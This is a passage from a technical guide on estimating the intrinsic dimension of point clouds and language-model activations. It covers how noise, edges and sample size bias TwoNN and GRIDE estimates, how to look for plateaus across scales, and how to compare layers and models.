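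Plotting the estimate against N on a logarithmic axis can help distinguish noise from geometric bias. When geometry makes the estimate too low, the curve rises but flattens as N grows. Noise makes the curve steepen, at least until the estimate approaches the number of coordinates and has to level off. Capelli's molecular estimates rose by about 2.8 per tenfold increase in N between 100 and 10,000 configurations, and by 2.0 between 10,000 and 100,000, so geometry appears to cause the rise.

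Using farther neighbours reduces the noise term, because the squared distance to the k-th neighbour grows as k^(2/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The reduction is much smaller when d is large.

| Dimension d | Growth of the noise term when N rises tenfold | Reduction from moving from the 2nd to the 200th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

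If noise doubles the estimate of a 20-dimensional cloud at the second neighbour, it still raises the estimate by more than 60% at the 200th. Using more distant neighbours can remove the effect of noise from a curve or a surface, but it removes much less from a cloud with the dimensions that researchers report for reasoning.

The effect of noise also depends on the estimator. Denti and colleagues generated 1,000 points from two- and five-dimensional Gaussians, placed them in a space with five more coordinates and added noise of 0.1. As the neighbourhood grew, GRIDE's overestimate shrank faster than that of either version of maximum likelihood, probably because GRIDE leaves out the shortest distances.

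### Noise in 4,096 coordinates

For D = 4,096, 2Dσ² is 8,192σ², so noise alone would place two copies of the same activation about 90σ apart. To keep the inflation of the squared distance below 10%, r² must be at least ten times 8,192σ², so the clean neighbours must be at least 286σ apart. The measured distance, which includes the noise, must be at least 300σ.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because the squared distance between two points sums their squared differences over all 4,096 coordinates. If two neighbours differ by δ in a typical coordinate, then r² = Dδ² and the inflation factor is 1 + 2σ²/δ², which does not depend on D. Keeping the inflation below 10% requires δ to be at least 4.5σ. An activation cloud can meet this condition if its neighbours differ in most coordinates. If they differ along only a few directions while the noise affects all of them, δ is small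 and the condition is much harder to meet.

The approximation holds over a wide range of r when D is this large. It requires r² to be well above the variation in |η|², which is about 181σ², so r must be well above 13σ. At r = 90σ the approximation is still reasonable, but the noise already doubles the estimate. A researcher could therefore find nearly the correct neighbours for every activation and still report twice the correct dimension.

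### A five-dimensional cube in 100 coordinates

Capelli tested the formula on his five-dimensional unit cube by recording it in 100 coordinates and adding noise to all of them. The last column gives the noise-free estimate of 4.85 multiplied by 1 + 2Dσ²/r². Here r is the radius at which a ball holds one other point on average, which is about 0.072 for 100,000 points.

| Noise σ | Estimate at N = 100 | Estimate at N = 100,000 | Value from the formula at N = 100,000 |
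|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.23 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| 0.002 | 4.42 | 5.67 | 5.6 |
| 0.005 | 4.62 | 9.54 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 5.33 | 19.26 | 23.7 |

Noise of 0.005, or 1/200 of the cube's side, nearly doubles the estimate. Added to each of 100 coordinates, it contributes a distance of 0.071, almost equal to the neighbour spacing. With 100 points, the spacing is 0.29 and the same noise has little effect, so a researcher who had only this small sample might conclude that the data were clean.

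The formula agrees well with the estimates at the two lower noise levels but gives too high a value at the highest. At that level, r² is 0.0051 and the variation in the noise's contribution is 0.0028, so the second condition of the derivation fails. Some points become neighbours only because their noise vectors are similar by chance.

### Fitting the noise term

Capelli then tried to recover the dimension by fitting two curves to the estimates between N = 100 and N = 100,000. One curve included only the geometric term, which shrinks as N^(−1/d) here because the cube has boundaries. The other also included the noise term.

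| Noise σ | Fitted d, geometric term only | Reduced chi-square | Fitted d, both terms | Reduced chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.04 ± 0.03 | 3.9 | 5.25 ± 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 0.002 | 6.29 ± 0.18 | 57 | 4.98 ± 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 40 ± 22 | 504 | 5.06 ± 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | no solution | – | 5.94 ± 0.15 | 18 |

Without the noise term, the fit can match a continuing rise in the estimates only with a limit far above them. At σ = 0.005, that limit is 40. Adding the noise term recovers the dimension to within about 1% at the two moderate noise levels.

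At σ = 0.01 the fit gives 5.94 with a stated uncertainty of 0.15, which is far too small because the true value is six such uncertainties away. The reduced chi-square of 18 does show that the fit is poor, since it means that the data typically miss the curve by about four times their random errors (the square root of 18 is 4.2). No choice of d, C and B makes the curve follow the data, because stronger noise brings in higher powers of N that the formula leaves out.

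Restricting the fit to smaller samples would not help. Even at N = 100, noise of 0.01 raises the estimate by about a quarter while the boundaries lower it by 15%, so no sample size in the tested range leaves both errors small.

A chi-square near 1 is necessary, but it does not prove the fitted dimension is correct. For the clean cube, adding the noise term lowered the chi-square from 3.9 to 1.8 but moved the fitted dimension from 5.04 to 5.25, farther from the true value. The extra term presumably absorbed some other small misfit. The check also needs a realistic estimate of the random errors, since overstated errors would make a poor fit look acceptable.

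This method would be harder to apply to a cloud of about 20 dimensions. Over the same thousandfold range of N, the noise term grows 16-fold for the cube but only doubles in 20 dimensions, where the smooth geometric term halves. Both of these changes are slow and steady, so the fit could hardly separate the two terms. Capelli's test with noise covers only five dimensions.

### Subtracting a measured noise level

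If the noise level is known, the derivation suggests a more direct correction. Let W be the average squared distance between two noisy copies of the same point. W equals 2Dσ² when every coordinate has the same noise, but it can be measured without assuming this. Subtracting W from every squared distance before computing the ratios approximately restores the clean distances. The inflation factor can also be written as

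s² / (s² − W)

where s is the measured neighbour distance. If W is 9% of s², the estimate is about 10% too high, and if W is half of s², it is twice the correct value.

The correction requires noise that is independent from point to point and spread over many directions. If the noise varies in only a few directions, its contribution differs greatly between pairs of points, and subtracting the average contribution makes some squared distances negative. The ratio of W to s² is still a useful warning then.

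### A failed calibration on spheres

Testing an estimator on known shapes before using it on a network can reveal a noise problem, provided one identifies the cause correctly. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested TwoNN for use on small networks with 32 units in each hidden layer. The test used 500 points on spheres of 1 to 8 dimensions, recorded in 32 coordinates with "isotropic noise of scale 0.05" (equal in all directions). TwoNN's estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and its estimate for a circle was 18.7 dimensions. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the networks' estimates.

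Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, to curvature over the distance between neighbours, and to the large number of coordinates relative to the dimension of the sphere. Without noise, none of these would produce an overestimate. On a clean circle of radius 1, the nearest of 500 points is about 0.006 away, and curvature at that distance changes the estimated dimension by a few parts in a million. Extra coordinates that are all zero leave every distance unchanged. On a clean eight-dimensional sphere, 500 points give an estimate of only about 7.6. A small sample also reduces the noise term, because the neighbours are farther apart.

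Noise is a better explanation, but the amount of noise depends on what the scale of 0.05 means. The paper doesn't state the radius of the spheres, or whether 0.05 is the standard deviation of each coordinate or the typical length of the whole noise vector. The table is for spheres of radius 1, and shows the distance that noise adds between two copies of a point and the dimension calculated from P(r) for the thickened shape.

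| Meaning of 0.05 | Distance added by noise | Calculated estimate, circle | Calculated estimate, eight-dimensional sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate | 0.40 | about 18 | about 10 |
| Whole vector | 0.07 | about 13 | about 7.7 |

In both cases the noise distance is far larger than the 0.006 separating neighbours on the circle. The noise turns the circle into a thick tube in 32 dimensions, so TwoNN measures mostly the noise. Noise of 0.05 in each coordinate gives an estimate close to the reported 18.7. Neighbours on the eight-dimensional sphere are about 0.59 apart, so the noise has much less effect there.

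The match is incomplete. An error of at least a factor of 2 would put the estimate for the eight-dimensional sphere at about 16 or more, well above the calculated 10. A smaller radius would bring the neighbours closer together and narrow the gap. Noise therefore accounts for the largest errors, and the rest probably comes from some unstated detail of the set-up.

The failed test shows that TwoNN is unreliable on data with as much noise as the spheres had. Adly chose the sample size and number of coordinates to match the networks' activations, but the description of the test gives no measured noise level for the activations. If the activations were much less noisy than the spheres, TwoNN might have been more accurate on them.

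### What counts as noise in activations

Unlike a laboratory instrument, which adds random error to what it measures, a network usually produces the same activation when it runs the same input under the same conditions. Anything that acts as noise must therefore come from the arithmetic or from variation in the inputs that the researcher does not want to count.

Noise from numerical precision is the easiest to calculate. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. Rounding a typical activation to this format changes it by about 0.15% of its length. The next table applies the requirement that neighbours differ by 4.5σ in a typical coordinate. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows assume equally spaced levels that extend to six times the typical coordinate size in each direction.

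| Storage of the activation | Noise σ, as a share of the typical coordinate size | Smallest neighbour difference for under 10% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, float16 | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| 8-bit levels | 1.4% | 6% |
| 4-bit levels | 23% | 103% |

These values are calculated for a single rounding, not measured in a model. A model rounds at every layer and the errors accumulate, so the true noise can be higher. A single very large coordinate can also dominate the noise, because its rounding error is proportional to its size. If its value is nearly the same for all points, it adds noise to the distances but contributes almost nothing to the differences between points.

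Rounding activations to 16 bits should have little effect on estimates for last tokens from unrelated prompts, because their activations are unlikely to differ by less than 1%. It matters more for near-duplicates, such as prompts that differ in one early word. Storing activations in 4 bits would distort almost any estimate.

Quantising a model's weights, which means storing them in fewer bits to save memory, changes the network once, and the changed network then processes every input. Two inputs with nearly the same activation before quantisation will usually have nearly the same activation afterwards. Quantisation deforms the cloud of activations but does not add an independent error to each point, so the 2Dσ² term does not describe the change.

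A researcher can measure the effect of precision by running the same inputs in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic and averaging the squared distance between each input's two activations. Doubling this average gives W, because both points in a pair have rounding error. Running the 16-bit model twice would not reveal this error, since identical runs usually repeat it.

Wording is likely to be a much larger source of variation. Two versions of a mathematics problem can have the same solution but different names, sentence order and vocabulary, all of which change the activations. This variation may be unwanted in a study of reasoning. Researchers can measure it in the same way, as the average squared distance between activations for paraphrases of one problem, and compare it with the distance between neighbours from different problems.

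However, wording is unlike the small uniform noise in Capelli's derivation. It probably varies in a limited number of directions, in some of them by as much as the problems do. Suppose the problems vary in 5 directions and the wording varies in 15 others by similar amounts. The cloud is then 20-dimensional at every distance the sample can resolve, and no choice of neighbours will isolate the 5 problem directions. The researcher has to change the data instead, either by fixing the wording or by averaging the activations of several paraphrases. Averaging m independent paraphrases divides W by m, so halving the remaining noise distance requires four times as many paraphrases.

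Whether a direction counts as noise depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone studying how a model represents style would keep the variation in wording and might average over the problems. Similarly, the molecule's small bond vibrations count towards Capelli's 24 dimensions but not towards the number of soft directions. Di Noia and colleagues say of their own method that how much information to regard as noise is "ultimately a choice of the field experts", and the threshold of their density test lets the user set that amount.

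Low variance alone is a weak reason to exclude a direction of activation, because later layers can amplify small differences and the direction may still affect the answer. One way to test this is to remove the variation along that direction and see whether the model's answers change. If they change, the direction counts towards the dimension of the reasoning representation, even though a nearest-neighbour estimate at larger distances would leave it out.

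## Checking an estimate across scales

Noise distorts an estimate most at short distances, while edges and uneven density distort it most at long ones. A researcher cannot tell from a single estimate which of these errors it contains, and so has to look for a plateau, a range of distances over which the estimate stays nearly constant. Decimation and GRIDE both vary the distance, and running both on the same point cloud is worthwhile.

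### The procedure in order

1. Remove exact duplicates, and inspect the smallest nearest-neighbour distances for near-duplicates.
2. Fix N, the number of points, and use the same N for every cloud in the study.
3. Run GRIDE on all N points with neighbour orders k and 2k, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
4. For the same values of k, divide the cloud at random into k disjoint subsets of N/k points, run TwoNN on each subset and average the results. Stop when the subsets have shrunk to about a hundred points.
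5. Plot both sets of estimates against the mean neighbour distance, with a logarithmic axis for distance.
6. Look for a plateau that appears in both curves.
7. Run the same code on synthetic data of known dimension with the same N, the same number of coordinates D and the same noise.

Steps 3 and 4 cover the same distances, because GRIDE at k uses neighbours about as far away as those TwoNN uses on N/k points. With 10,000 points, for example, GRIDE at k = 16 covers about the same distances as TwoNN on 16 subsets of 625 points. Doimo places each estimate on the horizontal axis at the average of the mean distances to the two neighbours used.

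Doimo also plots estimates against N divided by the average order of the neighbours. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, four estimators agreed at the same position on this axis, although some used all the images and others used subsets. The axis is convenient for comparing estimators on one cloud, but the spacing between successive values of k doesn't depend on the dimension, so you need measured distances to see how wide a range the sweep has covered.

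### Decimation compared with GRIDE

With decimation, the standard error of an estimate from a single subset is about d/√(N/k), so it grows with k. Averaging over all k disjoint subsets reduces the error to about d/√N. For GRIDE, which keeps every point, the second derivative of the log-likelihood gives an error of about d/√(kN). The table shows these errors for 10,000 points as percentages of d.

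| k | Points per subset | TwoNN, one subset | TwoNN, average of k subsets | GRIDE, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 625 | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 156 | 8% | 1% | 0.13% |

Because the balls overlap, GRIDE's errors are larger than the last column suggests. If the original points are independent, the spread between estimates from disjoint subsets is a sound measure of the random error, so it is useful to run decimation as well.

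For subsets of 156 points, the trimmed line fit has a bias of about 1%, as large as the random error of the average, so the likelihood form of TwoNN is better here. Denti and colleagues also found that decimation became biased at large distances. They took 50,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, added noise in one more direction and halved the subsets until each held 12 points. At a comparable distance, GRIDE's estimate was much closer to the true dimension of 2.

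The noisy spiral allows a direct comparison of TwoNN and GRIDE. TwoNN on 50 of the points uses neighbours as far away as GRIDE does with orders 100 and 200 on all 5,000. GRIDE gave 2.70, while TwoNN gave 3.54, with an interval from 2.68 to 4.68. The data have only three coordinates, so random error must account for part of the TwoNN estimate. With only five points, TwoNN gave 1.71, whereas GRIDE gave 1.00 using neighbours at nearly the same distance.

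This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of decimation because it uses only one subset of each size. Averaging the estimates from 100 disjoint subsets of 50 points would reduce the random error about tenfold. Denti and colleagues averaged over 30 samples in a further test on 1,000 points from each of four noisy shapes, and GRIDE's estimates were still almost always closer to the true dimension than those from decimated TwoNN.

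GRIDE has another advantage near the noise level. At a given average spacing, the distance to the first neighbour varies a great deal from point to point. Along a curve, its standard deviation is as large as its mean, whereas the standard deviation of the distance to the 16th neighbour is only about 25% of its mean. After decimation, some points therefore still have neighbours within the noise even when the average distance to a neighbour is well above the noise level.

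Doimo measured this effect on a spiral of 20,000 points in a plane, with noise of standard deviation σ in both coordinates. As the distance between neighbours grew, TwoNN still favoured 2 over the true dimension of 1 at an average distance of about 4σ, whereas GRIDE already favoured 1 at about 3σ. On a noisy spiral in three dimensions, GRIDE's estimate was 1.006 at a distance where TwoNN's was still 1.3.

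The two sweeps can also give similar estimates, as they did when Doimo ran both on activations from ResNet152, an image classifier, using 90,000 images. Both sets of estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, especially in layers with a high dimension. In the layer with the highest dimension, the TwoNN curve was less stable.

GRIDE's stated error can be misleadingly small when its assumptions fail. For points spread evenly in two dimensions, Doimo obtained 1.930 ± 0.001 at k = 256. This is below the true value of 2 by 70 times the stated error. The estimate was low because many of the large balls extended past the edge of the data.

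Doimo recommends comparing the observed neighbour ratios μ with the distribution that GRIDE assumes. If the density is constant and the estimate d is right, the values of μ^(−d) follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to k. The two-dimensional example had more large ratios than predicted, as expected near edges. The comparison can reveal a clearly wrong fit, but Doimo notes that it is hard to turn into a general numerical test.

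### A noisy plane and a noisy Swiss roll

Facco and colleagues tested their plateau method on 50,000 points spread evenly over a plane, with Gaussian noise in 20 further directions. For each subset size, they divided the points into disjoint sets, ran TwoNN on each and averaged the estimates. At noise levels σ of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the average estimate had a plateau at 2 for subsets of around 1,000 points. It rose for larger subsets and fell towards 1 for very small ones.

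A rough calculation, shown in the table, reproduces this pattern. It assumes a square plane of side 1 and treats σ as the standard deviation of the noise. Facco and colleagues call σ the variance, but noise with that variance would hide the plateau at 1,000 points on this plane. The typical distance is the radius at which a ball around a point contains one other point on average.

| Points in subset | Typical distance | Fall caused by edges | Rise caused by noise, σ = 0.0001 | Rise caused by noise, σ = 0.0002 |
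|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 points, both errors are below 0.02. From 100 to 10,000 points, the estimate stays within about 0.1 of the correct value of 2, while the distance between neighbours changes tenfold. This is strong evidence that the dimension is 2, because noise or edge effects large enough to matter would have changed considerably over that range.

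The calculation does not extend to the smallest subsets, where the estimate falls towards 1. Facco and colleagues explain this fall by noting that two points always lie on a line. Denti and colleagues found that GRIDE's estimates for cubes of 2 to 10 dimensions also collapsed towards 1 as the outer ball came to include nearly all the points. The far end of a sweep therefore contains no information about the dimension, even if the curve levels off there.

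Facco and colleagues repeated the test with a two-dimensional Gaussian rolled up into a Swiss roll, again with 50,000 points and 20 directions of noise. The plateau at 2 appeared at about 500 points for σ = 0.0001 and about 100 points for σ = 0.0002. Doubling the noise requires neighbours twice as far apart, which in two dimensions means a quarter as many points, or 125, close to the reported 100. The method found the correct dimension despite the uneven density and the curvature of the roll.

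### Faces and handwritten digits

The same method is harder to apply to images. Facco and colleagues analysed computer-made pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels. The pictures vary in three settings: horizontal pose, vertical pose and light direction. The estimate levelled off at 3.5 in subsets of more than about 400 pictures, slightly above the accepted value of 3.

The whole collection has 698 pictures according to Denti and colleagues, though Facco and colleagues give 598. If the dimension is 3.5, going from 400 to 698 pictures shortens the distance between neighbours by only about 15%. Doimo tested a wider range and found that both the GRIDE and TwoNN estimates stayed near 3.5 down to the equivalent of about 150 pictures, where neighbours are about 55% farther apart than in the full collection. At larger distances the estimates rose to about 4.

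For 1,032 handwritten 2s from the MNIST collection, Facco and colleagues found that the estimated dimension reached a plateau at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. They attribute the higher estimates from larger subsets to noise. The result is plausible, since earlier studies had put the dimension between 12 and 14. But the plateau adds little support because, in 13.4 dimensions, the distance between neighbours changes by only 4% between 300 and 500 images.

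If noise contributed 3 of the 13.4 dimensions, its contribution would change by only about 0.2 over this range. A single estimate from 500 images has a random error of about 0.7, and only two disjoint subsets of that size are available to average. The curve would therefore look flat whether or not noise had raised the estimate.

### How little distance a sweep covers in high dimensions

If the density is constant, the distance to the k-th neighbour is proportional to k^(1/d). Raising k from 1 to 64 therefore multiplies the distance by 64^(1/d), which is 8 in two dimensions but only about 1.2 in twenty.

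| Dimension d | Change in distance, k from 1 to 64 | Change in distance, k from 1 to 4,096 | Noise contribution left at k = 64 if the estimate has fallen by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 64 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The last column shows why a flat curve is weak evidence in high dimensions. When noise is small, its contribution to the estimate shrinks as k^(−2/d). Suppose noise is the only source of error and the estimate falls by 1 between k = 1 and k = 64. In two dimensions, almost all of the noise's contribution is gone by k = 64, but in twenty dimensions only a third is gone, so noise still adds 1.9 to the estimate. On a graph whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 50, a fall of 1 would look like a plateau.

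Noise also narrows the range of measured distances, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If noise doubles the squared distance to the first neighbour in a 20-dimensional cloud, the measured distance to the kth neighbour grows by 12% from k = 1 to k = 64, compared with 23% without noise.

Even without noise, an estimate can change little across scales and still be badly wrong. Doimo ran GRIDE on 32,000 points in a 50-dimensional cube. The estimate fell only 12%, from 34 with the first and second neighbours to 30 with the 16th and 32nd, but it was at least 32% too low throughout. For a two-dimensional cube, the corresponding estimates were 1.97 and 1.98.

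A very large k does not solve the problem. In a cloud of 10,000 points, GRIDE at k = 4,096 uses the 8,192nd neighbour, so each outer ball holds most of the data and it is no longer reasonable to assume constant density. Anyone who reports a plateau for such a cloud should therefore give the ratio of the plateau's largest distance to its smallest, so that readers can judge how much the plateau means.

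### Reading the shape of the curve

The descriptions below go along the curve from short distances to long ones. Distance increases as k rises in GRIDE and as the subsets shrink in decimation.

A steady fall in the estimate usually comes from noise, from edges and density peaks, or from both. Noise makes the curve steepest at short distances, while edges and density peaks make it steepest at long ones. For the handwritten 1s, the estimates from every method in Doimo's comparison fell from about 13 to 8. Facco and colleagues also found no plateau for a small RNA molecule, using 9,512 configurations and two measures of the distance between them. The estimates were about 9.5 and 8.5 with all the configurations and lower in smaller subsets, much as in clean artificial data. Without a plateau, these values describe the molecule at only one sample size, and their agreement does not show that either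 is near the limiting dimension.

A steady rise can occur when a ball reaches another fold of the data or when the data consist of small groups of similar points. Isolet, the collection of spoken letters, probably illustrates the second cause. It has 7,797 recordings, but 150 speakers and 26 letters allow only 3,900 combinations, or about two recordings of each. If the nearest neighbour of a recording is often the same speaker repeating the same letter, the first distance is unusually short, which makes the ratio μ large and the estimated dimension low.

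Doimo's results fit this explanation. TwoNN and GRIDE both gave lower estimates at the shortest distances than at intermediate ones. GRIDE levelled off at about 17.2 from roughly k = 2, where it no longer uses the first neighbour. TwoNN levelled off at about 16.0 in subsets of at most about 2,000 recordings, which leave out most recordings' partners. The pairs would also explain why Ong and colleagues found that estimates for Isolet fell as the sample grew.

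Several tokens from one answer, or several paraphrases of one problem, could produce the same kind of rise in a cloud of activations. A decimation sweep that divides the cloud by whole answers or problems, so that related points stay in the same subset, would help identify the cause. If these groups cause the rise, it should weaken in that sweep.

Two plateaus mean that the data have different dimensions at different distances, and both values can be correct. Doimo's spiral in the plane has dimension 2 when neighbours are closer than σ, because noise fills the plane at that scale, and dimension 1 when they are more than 10σ apart. A report should give both values with their distances. The noise plateau is unlikely to appear in activations with 4,096 coordinates. If the noise affects all of them, that plateau would lie near 4,096, far above any estimate that could be obtained from a realistic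 sample.

If the curve has no plateau, no single number describes the cloud's dimension. The researcher can still report the estimate at a stated distance, or fit the geometric and noise terms together if the range of distances is wide enough. Every curve has a least steep part, so finding one is not evidence of a plateau.

### Running the sweep on synthetic data

A synthetic control shows what the sweep looks like for a point cloud of known dimension. It should have the same N and D as the activations, and the same W, the average squared distance that noise adds between two copies of a point. The researcher generates controls with a range of true dimensions, for example 10, 20, 30 and 50, and compares their full curves with the measured one.

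This comparison can keep a researcher from misreading a plateau. If 32,000 activations gave a curve that fell from 34 at k = 1 to 30 at k = 16, it would resemble Doimo's curve for the 50-dimensional cube. Without the comparison, a researcher might report a dimension of about 32. But the match would not prove that the dimension is 50, because a noisy cloud or one with a different shape could produce a similar curve.

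Some estimators include a comparison of this kind. DANCo, which Doimo tested alongside GRIDE, measures the distances and angles between neighbours. It compares them with those in synthetic samples of the same size, spread evenly through balls of different dimensions, and selects the dimension that matches best. But evenly spread points are a poor model of activations if most of the activations' variance lies in a few directions.

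A more demanding control is a Gaussian cloud with the same variance as the activations along each of their principal directions. It has no curved structure, and its true dimension is the number of directions with non-zero variance. If its estimates match those of the activations across scales, the sweep provides no evidence that the activations lie on a curved low-dimensional surface, since their variances alone would account for the estimates.

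The control also shows whether the method can detect a plateau. If a noisy 20-dimensional cloud and a clean 25-dimensional cloud produce indistinguishable curves at the available sample size, the measured curve is not enough to tell which of them the data resembles.

### How language-model studies choose the scale

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) asked whether the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension also best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. For the language models, they took the last-token activations of 10,000 random 20-word passages. They ran GRIDE with 13 values of k from 1 to 4,096 and looked for a range where the estimate was stable.

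They chose k by eye. For simplicity, they used one k for all layers of a model, picking the value where the curve was flattest for as many layers as possible. WavLM, a speech model, behaved differently in its early layers, so they used k = 2 for the first third of its layers and k = 1 for the rest. Across all the models, the selected values ran from 1 to 128, which is equivalent to running TwoNN on 10,000 points down to 78. The selected k also varied within a single model, ranging from 16 to 64 at different stages of Pythia-6.9b's training.

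Cheng and colleagues then halved and doubled k to see whether the layer with the highest dimension changed. The table gives their results for the six language models.

| Model | Layers | Selected k | Peak layer at half of k | Peak layer at k | Peak layer at twice k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 12 | 64 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3b | 24 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| OPT-13b | 40 | 32 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
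| Pythia-160m | 12 | 128 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 128 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The peak did not move in two of the models and moved by up to four layers in the others. Cheng and colleagues point out that where the peak moved by four layers, the dimension varies little between layers. They also recalculated the correlation between a layer's dimension and how well it predicts brain scans. When they halved k, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for OPT-125m but changed by less than 0.1 for the other language models. The main result is therefore not very sensitive to small changes in k.

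Halving and doubling k tests the estimates over a narrow range of distances. In a 20-dimensional cloud, a twofold change in the number of neighbours changes the distance to the farthest of them by only 3.5%, though Cheng and colleagues describe it as a drastic change in neighbourhood size. They acknowledge that the estimates are stable by design, since they chose k where changing it had the least effect. A stronger test would repeat the correlation at all 13 values of k.

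When k is selected by eye, two people could choose different values from the same curves, and someone who had already seen the brain results could favour the k that agreed best with them, even without intending to. Nothing indicates that this happened here, and publishing the selected values and the effect of changing them lets readers scrutinise the choice. Writing down a rule before computing the correlations would remove most of the analyst's freedom to choose. For example, the rule could be to use the smallest k at which the estimate changes by less than 5% over a stated range of distances, and to report no dimension if no k meets this condition.

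Other studies give less detail about the choice of scale. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) applied GRIDE to 5,436 caption embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from image descriptions. They doubled the neighbour order at each step, which gave 12 estimates. The paper plots one value for each layer, but its methods section does not specify which of the 12 estimates this is.

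The choice could matter a lot for this cloud, because it contains six captions for each of 906 images. The five nearest neighbours of a caption may often be the other captions of the same image. An estimate at k = 1 or 2 would then mostly reflect differences in wording, while one at k = 64 would mostly reflect differences between images. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude from the curve that brain prediction peaks just after a phase of high dimension. This may hold at both scales, but checking it requires the curves for all 12 estimates.

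### What to report

A reader can interpret an estimate, or repeat it, if the report includes the following:

- **Number of points.** Give N after removing duplicates. If only some of the points supplied ratios, give their number as well as the number searched for neighbours.
- **Sampling unit.** State whether a point is a last token, any token or an average over an answer, and how many points come from the same prompt, problem or image.
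- **Neighbour orders.** Give k for each estimate, the pooling rule for maximum likelihood, and the rule for selecting k, including whether it was fixed before the main results were known.
- **Mean neighbour distance.** Give it for the selected k and for both ends of any claimed plateau. Add the typical distance between two random points and the distance that noise alone would produce, so that readers can judge the scale.
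- **Full curve.** Plot the estimates for every k and every subset size, including those at the far end where they collapse.
- **Interval.** Explain how it was calculated. An interval from independent samples or disjoint groups of answers is more reliable than one from GRIDE's formula at large k.
- **Synthetic control.** Give the true dimension, noise level and shape of each synthetic cloud, and plot its curve on the same axes as the activations.

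## Comparing estimates between layers, models and tasks

Equal sample sizes alone do not guarantee that the layer, model or task with the higher estimate of intrinsic dimension has the higher true dimension. Researchers who accept that their estimates are biased often argue that the ranking is still correct, even if every value is too low. Schulte and Rügamer argue that this does not hold for the layers of a neural network.

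### When a biased estimate still gives the right order

Suppose one cloud of activations gives an estimate of 30 and another gives 17. If both values are lower bounds, the second cloud could still have 100 dimensions. To conclude that the first has more, a researcher needs an upper limit below 30 for the second, or a reason to believe that both estimates fall short by similar amounts.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the dimension of the region of inputs that a network associates with a concept to the dimension of natural images of that concept. The comparison doesn't require the two estimates to have similar errors. The paper treats TwoNN's estimates for the networks as lower bounds, and the much lower estimates for natural images as reliable because the samples are large enough to estimate such low dimensions. If both assumptions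 hold, the networks' regions have the higher dimension, however much TwoNN underestimates it. Noise could break the first assumption by raising an estimate above the true dimension.

Most comparisons of activations instead assume that the estimates have similar errors. This requires the clouds to have equal N, because estimates change with N, as Capelli showed. The neighbours must also lie at comparable distances, which equal N and equal k do not ensure when the dimensions differ. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, so the best measure of distance is relative, such as the neighbour distance divided by the typical distance between two random points.

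The remaining requirement, that both estimates have a similar bias, is the hardest to meet. Underestimation grows with the true dimension, so two point clouds of different dimension have different biases even if they have the same shape. The table collects estimates from earlier sections, except for the circle and sphere values, which are calculated.

| Clouds compared at equal N | True dimensions | Estimates | Result |
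|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds, 10,000 points | 20 and 40 | 17 and 30 | Right order, but the gap shrinks from 20 to 13 |
| Gaussian cloud and Capelli's molecule, 10,000 points | 20 and 24 | 17 and 13.1 | Wrong order |
| Circle and eight-dimensional sphere with the same noise, 500 points | 1 and 8 | 18 and 10 | Wrong order |

The molecule ranks too low because it moves very little in most directions, and the circle ranks too high because noise distorts its closely spaced points more. The circle and sphere follow Adly's set-up, where the measured errors also varied widely with the true dimension. A biased estimate can therefore rank clouds correctly when they differ only in dimension, but differences in shape or noise can reverse the order.

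Linear measures of dimension also need to be compared at equal N. The participation ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals m when m directions have equal variance and the rest have none. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is highly biased in small samples. For Gaussian data, 1/estimate ≈ 1/(true value) + 1/N, so a true value of 100 gives an estimate of about 50 from 100 points and 91 from 1,000. Chun and colleagues propose a corrected version and report that it does not change with sample size, including for activations of a language model.

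### A test with known degrees of freedom

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested the ranking on sentences whose variety they controlled. They filled a 17-word template from 12 word categories with 50 words each. They made neighbouring words vary together in groups of one, two, three or four, which gave data sets with 12, 6, 4 and 3 degrees of freedom.

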